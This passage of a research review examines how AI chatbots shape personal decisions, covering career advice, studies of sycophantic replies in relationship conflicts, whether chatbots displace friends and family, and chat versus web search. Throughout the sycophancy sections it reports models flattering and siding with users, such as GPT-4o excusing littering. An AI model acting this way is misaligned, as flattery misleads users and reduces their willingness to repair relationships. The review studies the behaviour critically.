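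The students' language also shifted. Without AI, the share of sentences that portrayed the graduate as independent or ambitious was 12 percentage points higher for men than for women. The gap was 24 points with the biased model and 3 with the neutral one. A chatbot therefore made the students' writing more or less stereotyped than it was without AI, depending on its instructions. But the groups were small, and the students were planning someone else's career. People may be harder to steer when they plan their own.

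Studies of career coaching have looked at other outcomes. Ebner, Hofer and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI into career coaching*, compared people who used a scripted coaching chatbot with people on a waiting list, in a sample of 82. Over three weeks the chatbot reduced negative feelings, and people with fewer negative feelings afterwards tended to have clearer career goals. A clearer goal may be a sign of good thinking, but it can also come from giving up on alternatives too early.

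Some people would like the chatbot to decide for them. In *Letters from Future Self* (2025), young adults explored their careers with an AI that played an older version of themselves. One of them said, "I wish my future self would just tell me the answer".

The clearest sign that automated career advice can widen a job search comes from an older tool that was not a chatbot. The researchers described their trial with 300 jobseekers in Edinburgh for the World Economic Forum (2016). Their algorithm used statistics on which occupations people move between to suggest alternatives to the job a person had searched for. DDI's *Digital career advisor boosts prospects for jobless, study suggests*, a report from an Edinburgh data-innovation programme, gives a 44% increase in job interviews for the group that tested the tool. The researchers say that conventional search tools suggest a narrower range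 of jobs. They designed their algorithm to widen that range, whereas a chatbot may only answer the question about the job the user named.

Two registered experiments come closer to testing how chatbots affect career choices, but their registry entries describe only their plans. *Experimental Study on the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* had 93 Chinese students rate six jobs with or without AI, which could show whether students who used AI came to prefer the same jobs. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* compares advice from people, AI and both among about 4,000 jobseekers. It also randomly varies whether the AI only recommends an option or also tries to persuade jobseekers to take it and helps them act on it.

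## Relationship conflicts: agreeable replies and the willingness to apologise

Anthropic found that Claude sometimes sided with users in relationship conflicts after hearing only their account. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how such agreement affects people. (This is a different paper from the study of requests for verdicts, whose first author is also named Cheng.) In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, people who got a reply approving of their part in a conflict felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends than people told they had behaved badly.

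### How often chatbots side with the user

Before running the experiments, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models approve of what users do. A language model labelled each reply as explicitly approving of the user's action, explicitly disapproving of it, approving only by implication, or neutral. The action endorsement rate is the share of explicit approvals among all explicit approvals and disapprovals. If 100 replies contain 30 explicit approvals, 10 explicit disapprovals and 60 that take no explicit side, the rate is 75%.

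On 3,027 general advice questions, replies from Reddit users and professional columnists had an approval rate of 39%. The paper describes the models' rate as 48% higher on average, meaning 48 percentage points. In a version with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list each model's rate, from 77% for Mistral-7B to 94% for DeepSeek-V3. These average 87%, so the models approved more than twice as often as people did. The paper's headline figure of 49% appears to be the average of this gap and the gaps for two other sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47), so it is also in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's view, but 49% more than 39% would be only 58%, compared with the models' 87%.

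The gap looks smaller when the count includes replies that took no explicit side, which made up 69% of the human replies and 57% to 86% of the models', depending on the model. GPT-4o explicitly approved in 19% of all its replies and people in 12%, while two of the smaller models approved about as rarely as people. Cheng and colleagues left out the unclear replies because they were harder to label consistently. Two human annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether a reply approved or disapproved, but only 49% of the time when they also had to identify implied approval and neutrality.

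The second set consists of 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, the top comment said the poster was in the wrong. One poster had visited a park without bins and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree branch. The top comment replied that the lack of bins was deliberate, because visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o found the visitor not at fault and wrote, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable".

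When Cheng and colleagues asked for only a verdict, the models judged the poster not at fault in 51% of cases on average. The human rate was 0% because the researchers had selected only posts where people had judged the poster to be at fault. When the models could write a full reply, they endorsed the poster in 56% of cases.

The third set contains 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents or copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models' rates averaged 47% and ranged from 22% for Qwen2.5-7B to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5's rate was 57%, although it took an explicit side on only 8% of the statements. Cheng and colleagues took single sentences from longer posts on another Reddit forum, so the models lacked context that a friend would have had. The researchers had no human replies to these statements for comparison.

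### Three experiments on apologising

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit. In one, a man spending Christmas at his brother's house tells his parents that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. The sister-in-law finds out about the announcement and cries for the rest of the day. Some participants read a reply saying that he had handled the situation "as cautiously as possible". The comparison group read a reply saying that he was in the wrong, and that such insensitivity was probably why his sister-in-law was not close to the family.

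Participants then wrote a message to the other person. On seven-point scales, they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict that resembled an example, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. They discussed their own conflict with GPT-4o over eight turns. Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and a comparison version to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both had to stay polite and empathic.

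The table shows how far people who received the agreeable replies differed from those who received the critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or to AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
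| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The live chat was the most realistic of the three experiments and had the smallest effects. Judging by its percentages, people rated their own rightness at about 4.2 out of 7 after the critical chatbot and about 5.2 after the agreeable one. Willingness to make amends was about 5 after the critical chatbot and about 4.5 after the agreeable one, so even the agreeable chatbot's group leaned towards making amends on average. People may be harder to sway about a quarrel they have lived through than about one they have just read about.

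The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies. Some opened with "Hey there" and sounded like a close friend, while others made the same points in neutral language. Tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. In the second experiment, everyone read neutral replies, but Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written them and others that an AI had. The stated source made no detectable difference to either outcome. People trusted the reply less and rated its quality lower when they thought an AI had written it, but approval swayed them just as much.

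Telling people that a chatbot flatters them may not help much either. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, cite a later experiment with warning labels. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot, but did not reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt or whether they meant to make amends.

In the live chats, fewer than one in ten of the agreeable chatbot's replies mentioned the other person's point of view, while the critical chatbot's replies did so much more often. That omission might explain why people became less willing to apologise. But the analysis was exploratory, and an instruction to treat the user as justified could make the chatbot leave out the other person's view and separately make the user less willing to apologise. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need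 to test a chatbot that agrees with the user but also describes how the other person might see things.

### Ratings of the agreeable chatbot

Participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. In the first and third experiments, they also said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Their trust was 6% to 8% higher in its competence and 6% to 9% higher in its integrity. Each person saw only one version, so nobody chose between an agreeable chatbot and a critical one.

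Participants in the live chats did not seem to notice the slant. When they wrote about their impressions, 7% of those with the agreeable chatbot called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those with the critical one. Hardwig argues that laypeople can defer rationally only if they have some way to tell which advisers deserve it, and few of these participants seem to have had a way to tell.

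In the second experiment, approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a reputation for objectivity makes flattery more harmful. That may be right, but participants rated the adviser's objectivity after reading the reply, and some may have rated it higher because the reply had persuaded them.

### What the comparison leaves open

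The effects held when Cheng and colleagues adjusted for the type of conflict and for participants' demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. The study leaves little doubt that the two kinds of reply had different effects, but it is much less clear how either compares with using no chatbot, because every participant received advice and only afterwards rated how right they thought they were.

If people in the live chat would have rated themselves 5.2 without advice, the agreeable chatbot had no effect and the critical one lowered their rating by a point. If they would have rated themselves 4.2, the agreeable chatbot caused the whole difference. People in a quarrel often start out thinking they are right, so the critical chatbot may well account for a good part of the gap.

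Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, explaining that people often took neutral replies as approval. They suggest that flattery may leave users "worse off than if they had not sought advice at all", but their experiments could not test this.

The critical chatbot had to find the user at fault whatever they had done, even though the experimenters had asked for ambiguous conflicts in which either side might be right. Some of the people it criticised had probably done nothing wrong, and for them a greater willingness to apologise is not an improvement.

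Of the two experimental chatbots, the agreeable one was closer to real products. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same conversations to ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, both approved of users about as often as the agreeable chatbot had. However, those conversations included the experimental chatbots' replies, which may have influenced the new ones. The researchers had also told both of their chatbots not to suggest any action unless the user asked about one. Without that instruction, an ordinary chatbot might tell the bookkeeper she was right in a quarrel with her sister and, in the same reply, encourage her to ring and make up.

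Participants reported what they were willing to do, but nobody checked whether they did it. The closest measure of behaviour was the messages they wrote to the other person in the imagined conflicts. In these, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. But the recipient was fictional, and the instructions asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so the message partly repeats the rating. The experiments also did not measure how much participants blamed the other person, which can stay the same while someone grows surer of their own conduct.

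A single sitting also could not reveal slower changes. Stanford (2026) quotes the lead author's worry that people will "lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations", a loss that would take months or years to show.

### Whether strangers are a fair standard

In July, *Science* published an exchange about the human baseline. Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that the experiments show a causal effect but raises questions about their method. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes more of the letter. In it, Meng argues that highly rated comments and expert replies may not reflect how people respond to one another in real life, where they often flatter too. Meng adds that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and so attract fewer users.

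In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the original researchers agree that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral. They report similar results with judgments from paid online workers instead of Reddit's. They write that it "remains an open question" whether people close to the user would side with the user as often as a chatbot does. This may be the most important question for the bookkeeper, because without a chatbot she would probably complain about her sister to a friend, who might well take her side.

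Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, showed 200 Americans Reddit posts from the same collection in which the top comment had found the poster in the wrong. The participants agreed 62% of the time and thought the poster was not in the wrong 27% of the time. Some of the 51% of cases in which models said the poster was not in the wrong are therefore probably reasonable disagreements.

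The 39% baseline for general advice is uncertain too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose team includes the lead author of the *Science* study, used a newer model and slightly revised instructions to label human replies from the same collection, and classed 51% to 53% of them as approving. By the same method, 83% of replies from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were approving. Chatbots seem to approve more than people do, but the size of the gap depends on how researchers label the replies.

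### Newer models

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, and the newest model they tested was GPT-5. Later models still lean towards the user. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models from 17 companies, including some released by September 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, though newer models were not more sycophantic than older ones. The test compared models with one another and with an even balance of arguments, not with human advisers.

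Whether models side with the user in the Reddit conflicts depends on how siding is defined. Isley and colleagues had models judge each post twice, once as the poster told it and once retold neutrally in the third person. A model that flatters its user should blame the poster more in the neutral version. A score of 0.5 means the verdict did not shift, and higher scores mean more leniency towards the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

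Yet the paper's counts imply that the three newer models found the poster in the wrong in only about half the cases where Reddit did, which is close to the 2025 result. If a model is just as lenient towards a stranger, its disagreement with Reddit is hard to explain as flattery of the person asking.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, asked models to judge 1,000 conflicts, once from each side's account. In one conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother describes "a much-needed night with my coworkers". A model counts as sycophantic if it finds neither narrator at fault when judging their own account. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface that software developers use, but in only 43% through the consumer app.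 ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides more often in the app, by 24 percentage points.

The models could answer only that the narrator was or was not at fault, so answering "not at fault" about a quarrel in which nobody behaved badly would also count as sycophancy. Even so, the gaps between apps and programming interfaces are a problem for earlier research, most of which did not test the apps people use. When Klem and Peters combined four measures of sycophancy, the rate was higher in the app for three of the four models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 63.8% in the app and 45.4% through the programming interface.

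Three of those four measures cover softer behaviour, such as validating feelings or phrasing criticism indirectly, and higher scores on them are not always bad. When Isley and colleagues rewrote blunt Reddit comments to be more considerate, scores on such measures rose sharply, although the verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases. Readers preferred the considerate versions, even if they thought the poster was in the wrong. In the *Science* experiments, a warm tone did not make people less willing to apologise.

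The two verdict tests used different models, but their results may be consistent. Retelling a story in the third person probably keeps most of the facts the poster chose, whereas telling it from the other party's side adds new ones. A chatbot may therefore favour whoever tells the story because it has only their version, even if it has no tendency to please them. If so, the bookkeeper would gain little by presenting the quarrel with her sister as a friend's, and would need to describe it as her sister would.

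## Whether the chatbot displaces friends and family

Friends and relatives can correct a one-sided chatbot because they know things the user left out or never knew, but only if the user still talks to them. The bookkeeper's sister, for instance, remembers what the bookkeeper said about her last manager. The bookkeeper could also ring her sister and ask for her side of the quarrel instead of guessing it.

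Talking less with friends and family does not always make a decision worse. Friends flatter too, as Meng argued in *Science*, and someone who replaces an indulgent friend with a careful chatbot may hear more objections. Still, several advisers usually favor different choices, while a sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user already favors. The bookkeeper's sister might urge caution, for example, while her best friend might dislike the manager even more than the bookkeeper does.

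### What people want from a confidant

Between January and April 2026, researchers ran a series of preregistered experiments in the United States to test whether a flattering chatbot changes how people feel about confiding in others. They first asked 228 people to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice, then to rate how important it was to get each of four kinds of support from a conversation about it: emotional support, esteem (reassurance about one's own worth or abilities), information and certainty. Some people rated a conversation with someone close to them, and others rated one with an AI chatbot. People typically looked to friends and family for emotional support and esteem.

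In the next experiment, 391 people discussed a situation of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. They rated the sycophantic chatbot higher on emotional support and esteem. People could therefore turn to a flattering chatbot instead of a friend even if its advice is no better. When the bookkeeper calls her sister, mainly for sympathy, she may also get an awkward reminder about her last manager. If the chatbot has already given her sympathy, she may not call and may never hear the reminder.

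Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, which tends to agree with users even when it isn't instructed to. To make the neutral version, the researchers had the model write a reply, then removed any praise or validation in a second step. The neutral chatbot was therefore probably less agreeable than the products people use, so the difference between a deliberately flattering chatbot and an ordinary one may be smaller than the experiments found.

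Another 592 people named the person they would normally ask about their situation, talked to one of the two chatbots, and then imagined discussing the situation with that person. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected that being understood would take more effort (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that the conversation with the chatbot had been enough (d = 0.26) than those who had used the other one. Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ.

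These effects are small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had used the sycophantic chatbot would expect more effort about 55% of the time (d = 0.18), compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect. For the sense of having talked enough, the figure is about 57%. The effects were no weaker among people who had named someone very close to them.

The researchers did not check whether anyone went on to have the conversation they had imagined. People often have conversations they expect to be difficult, particularly with someone close, such as a sister, who will ring them if they don't ring first.

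### Three weeks of flattery

To look for slower changes, the same team randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that pointed out flaws in their reasoning, or no chatbot. The sample matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each about a personal topic they picked from a list of 16. The researchers wrote each topic so that the user was considering or had already done something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

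That choice made it easy for flattery to do harm. The researchers found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more focused on the user and less considerate of other people. The effects might be smaller in everyday use, where many questions leave a chatbot less room to be wrong.

Every week, people rated how likely they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was smaller with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot said they were nearly as likely to turn to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot, with average ratings of 5.51 and 5.70 respectively.

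But they did not spend less time with other people than users of the neutral chatbot did. This is the outcome closest to actual behaviour, and it is evidence against a large or quick withdrawal from friends. It is weaker evidence about whether people still seek advice from them. The bookkeeper could spend every Sunday with her sister as usual and never bring up her job, because she feels she has already talked it through. Her sister would lose the chance to object, but a researcher who recorded only the hours they spent together would see no displacement.

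The sycophantic chatbot also did not make people more certain than the neutral one did, or lower their intellectual humility (their readiness to accept that they might be wrong). If flattery cuts people off from those who disagree, it can apparently do so without first making them more sure of themselves.

The group without a chatbot is of limited use here because its members completed only the first and last surveys. The questions about where people would seek advice and how satisfying they found their social lives were in the surveys given during the three weeks. The reported differences on those questions therefore show the effect of a chatbot's flattery, but not how people would have felt without a chatbot.

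The researchers found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. But with average effects this small, even a sizeable difference between such groups would be hard to detect.

People might also withdraw from friends because a flattering chatbot turns them against the other person in a conflict. Cheng and colleagues did not measure blame in their experiments on apologising, but the researchers who ran the three-week trial measured it in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. They found no sign that a sycophantic chatbot made users blame the other person more or made them worse at seeing that person's point of view, though even a study of this size could miss a slight increase in blame. Perhaps users find their friends harder work without thinking less of them.

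The researchers argue that small changes matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. That is true if the changes last, but three weeks is too short to tell whether they do. They might grow as the habit sets in, or fade once the novelty of being constantly understood wears off.

### Whether a chatbot that knows the user makes a difference

A chatbot that remembers the bookkeeper's quarrel from last month may seem more like a confidant than one that starts fresh each time. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested this at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their 992 participants discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Topics included someone who drained their energy, a time when someone had hurt them, and a difficult conversation they needed to have.

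The researchers compared a chatbot that kept nothing from one day to the next with two personalised versions. In the memory group, the chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. In the survey group, it received a summary of a long questionnaire the person had completed before the trial, covering work, personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. With memory, the bookkeeper's chatbot would have a summary on Thursday of what she had told it on Wednesday. With the survey, it would have information from the first day that she worked full-time and worried a lot, but no record of what she had said the day before.

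Most of the changes came with repeated use, regardless of what the chatbot knew. People in all three groups felt closer to it with every session and rated it more competent and more useful. They also became more willing to act on its advice, by 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a point between the first day and the last. By the end, they found it more acceptable for people to seek care and friendship from AI.

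Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot, and at first it made them less willing to take its advice. After the first session, willingness to act on the advice was 0.34 points lower in the memory group than in the comparison group, and 0.39 points lower in the survey group. By the fifth day, the survey group's gap had roughly halved. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a stranger seems to know them, but the memory chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so this cannot explain its first-day result. As the researchers note, both personalised chatbots also had different instructions from the comparison chatbot, which may be the real cause.

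In the British trial of personal advice, people were slightly more likely to follow personalised advice than advice that didn't use their personal information. This needn't conflict with the DeepMind team's result, because Luettgau and colleagues asked people weeks later what they had done, while the DeepMind team asked people on the day what they would do.

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would accept bad suggestions after a week with the chatbot. They asked participants to list uses for a paperclip, promised a bonus for each workable one, and offered 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Half of the suggestions were impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. Neither kind of personalisation made people accept more of the impossible ones. However, most people can easily see that a paperclip won't do these things, and it is much harder to see what is wrong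 with a theory about a family member.

### Comfort with asking other people

Before and after the five days, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking an acquaintance, a friend, an expert such as a therapist, and a chatbot for personal advice. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking people fell in the comparison and memory groups. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. That group ended up more comfortable asking experts than the comparison group was (d = 0.29). The difference for friends was similar (d = 0.25) but fell just short of statistical significance.

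The change is in the direction that people who worry about displacement would predict, but the trial cannot show that the chatbot caused it, because every participant used one. People who spend a week thinking about who drains them and who has hurt them might feel less like confiding in others even if they had only written in a diary. A comparison group that reflected on the same topics without AI would have shown whether the chatbot made a difference.

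After the paper's trial, participants were 0.62 points less comfortable asking a friend than asking the chatbot, on a seven-point scale and after adjusting for their earlier answers. For acquaintances, the gap was 1.26 points. These figures compare comfort with people and comfort with the chatbot at the end of the week, so they don't measure how far comfort with people had dropped. The question about chatbots also changed. Before the trial, participants rated their comfort with chatbots in general, with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, and afterwards they rated their comfort with the one they had just used for five days. Some of the gap may therefore reflect familiarity with that chatbot.

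It is unclear why the survey group differed. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file of personal data seems like a machine and so doesn't take a friend's place, while one that remembers yesterday's conversation seems more human. But comfort with asking people also fell in the comparison group, whose chatbot forgot everything overnight and so should not have seemed especially human. The result may also be due to chance. The researchers compared two personalised groups with the comparison group on three kinds of human adviser, and only one of those six differences was clearly significant.

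### Two weeks without AI

People who say they would feel less comfortable asking a friend may still ask one. An experiment that took AI away from existing users provides better evidence of what people do. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days. The comparison group of 319 gave them up for one day, which made it harder for participants to guess what the researchers expected to find.

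In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), participants installed a browser extension to enforce their break. The extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. About 81% of the group taking a two-week break and 92% of the group taking a one-day break kept to it.

Over the two weeks, after adjusting for where each group started, people who had given up AI reported 0.18 standard deviations more in-person interactions than the comparison group. They also felt more supported by others and less lonely, both by about 0.10 standard deviations. In daily surveys they reported more social interactions, and the difference grew over the two weeks. The two groups' working hours did not differ detectably, so the extra contact did not replace work. Mood and general well-being did not differ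 either.

Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group to describe how their social interactions had changed. About 42% of the answers described little or no change, and nearly as many described an improvement. In 7.7%, people said they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for something they would otherwise have asked AI, which is the reverse of displacement as defined here. The true share is probably higher, because the question was about social life in general and some people may not have thought to mention asking a colleague for help. The extra contact could also have had other causes. In 9.2% of answers, people mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, which might result from giving up any absorbing app.

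These results still rely on self-reports. Participants knew they had given up AI, and those who expected the break to make them more sociable may have remembered the fortnight as more sociable than it was. According to Dolan, the researchers had planned the study to detect differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations, three times the effect they found on loneliness, and their main analysis departed from the plan they had registered. The registered analysis gave similar estimates. Loneliness was still lower two weeks after the break ended among the 442 people who answered a final survey.

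The experiment is also limited as evidence about personal decisions, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Most of the questions that people took back to colleagues and relatives were therefore probably practical. Such questions may matter more to the bookkeeper than they seem to. If she asks a former colleague how to fix a spreadsheet, they may well end up talking about his new job, whereas a chatbot would just give her the formula. This is a guess that Zhao and colleagues did not test.

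People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer became less lonely than newer users when they gave AI up. How much time they normally spent on it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. If so, trials that last five days or three weeks may stop before most of the displacement happens. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways, so a study would have to follow the same people for years to confirm this explanation.

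In the three-week trial, the sycophantic chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others compared with another chatbot. This need not conflict with the finding that people had more contact with others without AI. A neutral chatbot answers as quickly as a flattering one and is just as available at midnight, so it may replace as many conversations. If so, making chatbots less sycophantic would give the bookkeeper a more balanced reply, but might not make her more likely to ring her sister.

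## Chat compared with web search: how widely people look

A chatbot can give a one-sided reply without flattering anyone, because the question may already point to one side. Suppose the bookkeeper types "What are the signs that it's time to leave a job?" An accurate reply lists the signs, and after a bad week with her manager she will recognise most of them. If she types "What are the risks of quitting without another job?", an equally accurate reply covers lost income and how long a job search can take. She faces the same decision both times, but each reply covers only one side of it. Leading questions can also narrow what she reads through a search engine, so researchers have tested whether people ask more of them in a chat.

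### Leading questions in the 2024 experiments

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research a disputed policy, such as cancelling student debt, and write a short essay about it. (Nikhil Sharma is not the Sharma whose papers were described earlier.) Each person used a web search, a chatbot built on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 articles for each topic, which the researchers had chosen to balance the two sides.

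The researchers took the share of each person's queries that leaned towards their existing view and subtracted the share that leaned against it. Someone who favours debt relief and asks three questions about its benefits and one about its costs would score 50%. The average was 1.5% with web search, 15.0% with the chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that gave links, so the links did not make people's questions more balanced. People made only three or four queries each, so a score of 15% is about one extra question favouring the person's own view for every two people.

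People seem to have written longer and more opinionated queries to the chatbot than to the search engine. One person asking the chatbot about debt relief described American college as "disgusting overpriced and greedy". But web searchers could also be selective when they chose which results to open. On average, they clicked on 4.5 articles that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it. The query score does not count those clicks.

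Opinions on the policy barely moved in any group, and the essays were equally one-sided. Everyone then read two new articles, one from each side. But chatbot users agreed more with the article on their own side by 1.8 or 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points for web searchers. A single session of leading questions may therefore affect how people respond to the next argument before it affects their opinion.

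In a second experiment, 148 new people used a chatbot that Sharma and colleagues had set up to either support or oppose each user's view. The comparison group was the 75 people who had used the neutral chatbot in the first experiment, so assignment between that group and the other two was not random. The query score was 42.9% with the agreeing chatbot, 15.6% with the neutral one and 12.3% with the dissenting one. People apparently asked more leading questions because the chatbot agreed with them, and hardly fewer when it dissented. Users of the dissenting chatbot wrote less one-sided essays than the neutral group, though the difference was only borderline significant.

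*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) examined a more personal subject, nutrition and meal planning. For eight days, participants learned about it with either ChatGPT or Google, with Google's AI summaries switched off, and described their searches in a diary. They started with a narrow question in 33% of the ChatGPT entries and 4% of the Google entries. They checked what they found against another source in 3% of the ChatGPT entries and 19% of the Google entries. Only 35 of the 80 participants finished, and the two groups' scores on a final test did not differ significantly.

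Some people had good reason to ask narrow questions. One person asked ChatGPT how much protein, fat and carbohydrate they needed and gave their height, weight and activity level, which a dietitian would also want to know. The bookkeeper, too, should mention her five months of savings. But someone who starts from their own case may never find out what else they could have asked.

### How the wording of a question changes beliefs

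Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined whether leading questions affect what people end up believing, in 21 studies with 9,906 people. They first asked 768 people what they believed about subjects such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then had them write a search term to learn more. The search terms tended to lean toward what people already believed, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24. Only 9% to 34% of the terms leaned either way, depending on the subject, and the rest were neutral.

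The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and the correlation was almost as high excluding that 8%, so most people who search this way apparently don't mean to.

Leung and Urminsky then assigned people search terms, so that any difference in beliefs would come from the results. People who had googled "caffeine health benefits" rated caffeine's effect on health at 5.06 out of 7, compared with 3.51 for those who had googled "caffeine health risks" and 4.43 for a third group who had searched for both benefits and risks. In another study, 52% of students who had searched for the benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for the risks.

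Chatbot answers had a similar effect. In a study of 774 people, each person read ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite prompts, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Although the replies acknowledged the other side, the two groups' beliefs differed by about half a standard deviation on nuclear energy, gas prices and crime. With Google, the gap had been much larger for nuclear energy (1.39 standard deviations) and smaller for crime (0.29). Neither tool consistently produced the larger gap, and the comparison is rough because the studies used different participants.

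Experiments that assign people a leading search phrase show how much wording can matter, but they overstate its usual effect because most people choose neutral words. In a study that better reflects everyday searching, about half of the 751 participants googled caffeine in their own words, and the rest used a balanced phrase. For every point by which people's beliefs had differed beforehand, they still differed by 0.64 points after searching in their own words and by 0.55 after the balanced search. Most of the persistence in their beliefs therefore didn't come from how they worded the search.

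### What happened when the answers were broader

Leung and Urminsky also tested remedies. A second search did not weaken the link between people's beliefs before and after, though that study had only 130 participants. Asking people beforehand to imagine how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs roughly halved the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups.

Changing the chatbot's answer shifted people's views without any effort from them. The researchers had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer, and the other gave a balanced answer with several perspectives. People who got the balanced answer had a more positive view of ageing minds afterwards (an average rating of 3.98 versus 3.40) and found the reply just as useful and relevant. The study did not test whether their view was more accurate, but it suggests that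 a chatbot can add the side a user left out without annoying them, at least on a subject where few people have strong feelings.

A chatbot designed this way could answer the bookkeeper's question about the signs that it's time to leave, then add what people tend to overlook when they quit. That would correct a one-sided question about two options she already has in mind, but it wouldn't show her a third option she has never considered.

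### Asking only for what one expects to find

*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) reports an experiment on options that people don't know about. In March and April 2026, Allu and Kagan asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to choose a live event from a catalogue of about 4,000. Some people used a conventional menu with a search box, some used only a chatbot, and some had both. Only the menu displayed the catalogue's three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre).

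The researchers measured how much people valued the event they had picked by offering them a series of choices between a ticket and sums of money up to $50. One participant in 20 received what they had chosen, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

| Interface | Categories searched, out of three | Searches for something not in the catalogue | Minutes spent searching | Average value of chosen event |
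|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | 1.87 | 0.60 | 2.75 | $27.93 |
| Chatbot only | 1.10 | 1.17 | 3.57 | $24.97 |
| Both | 1.62 | 0.36 | 2.91 | $30.44 |

People who had only the chatbot searched fewer categories and more often asked for things that weren't there. One looked for "food related events", though the menu would have shown there were none. Chatbot users valued their chosen event significantly less than people who had both tools, but the difference between them and people who had only the menu could be due to chance.

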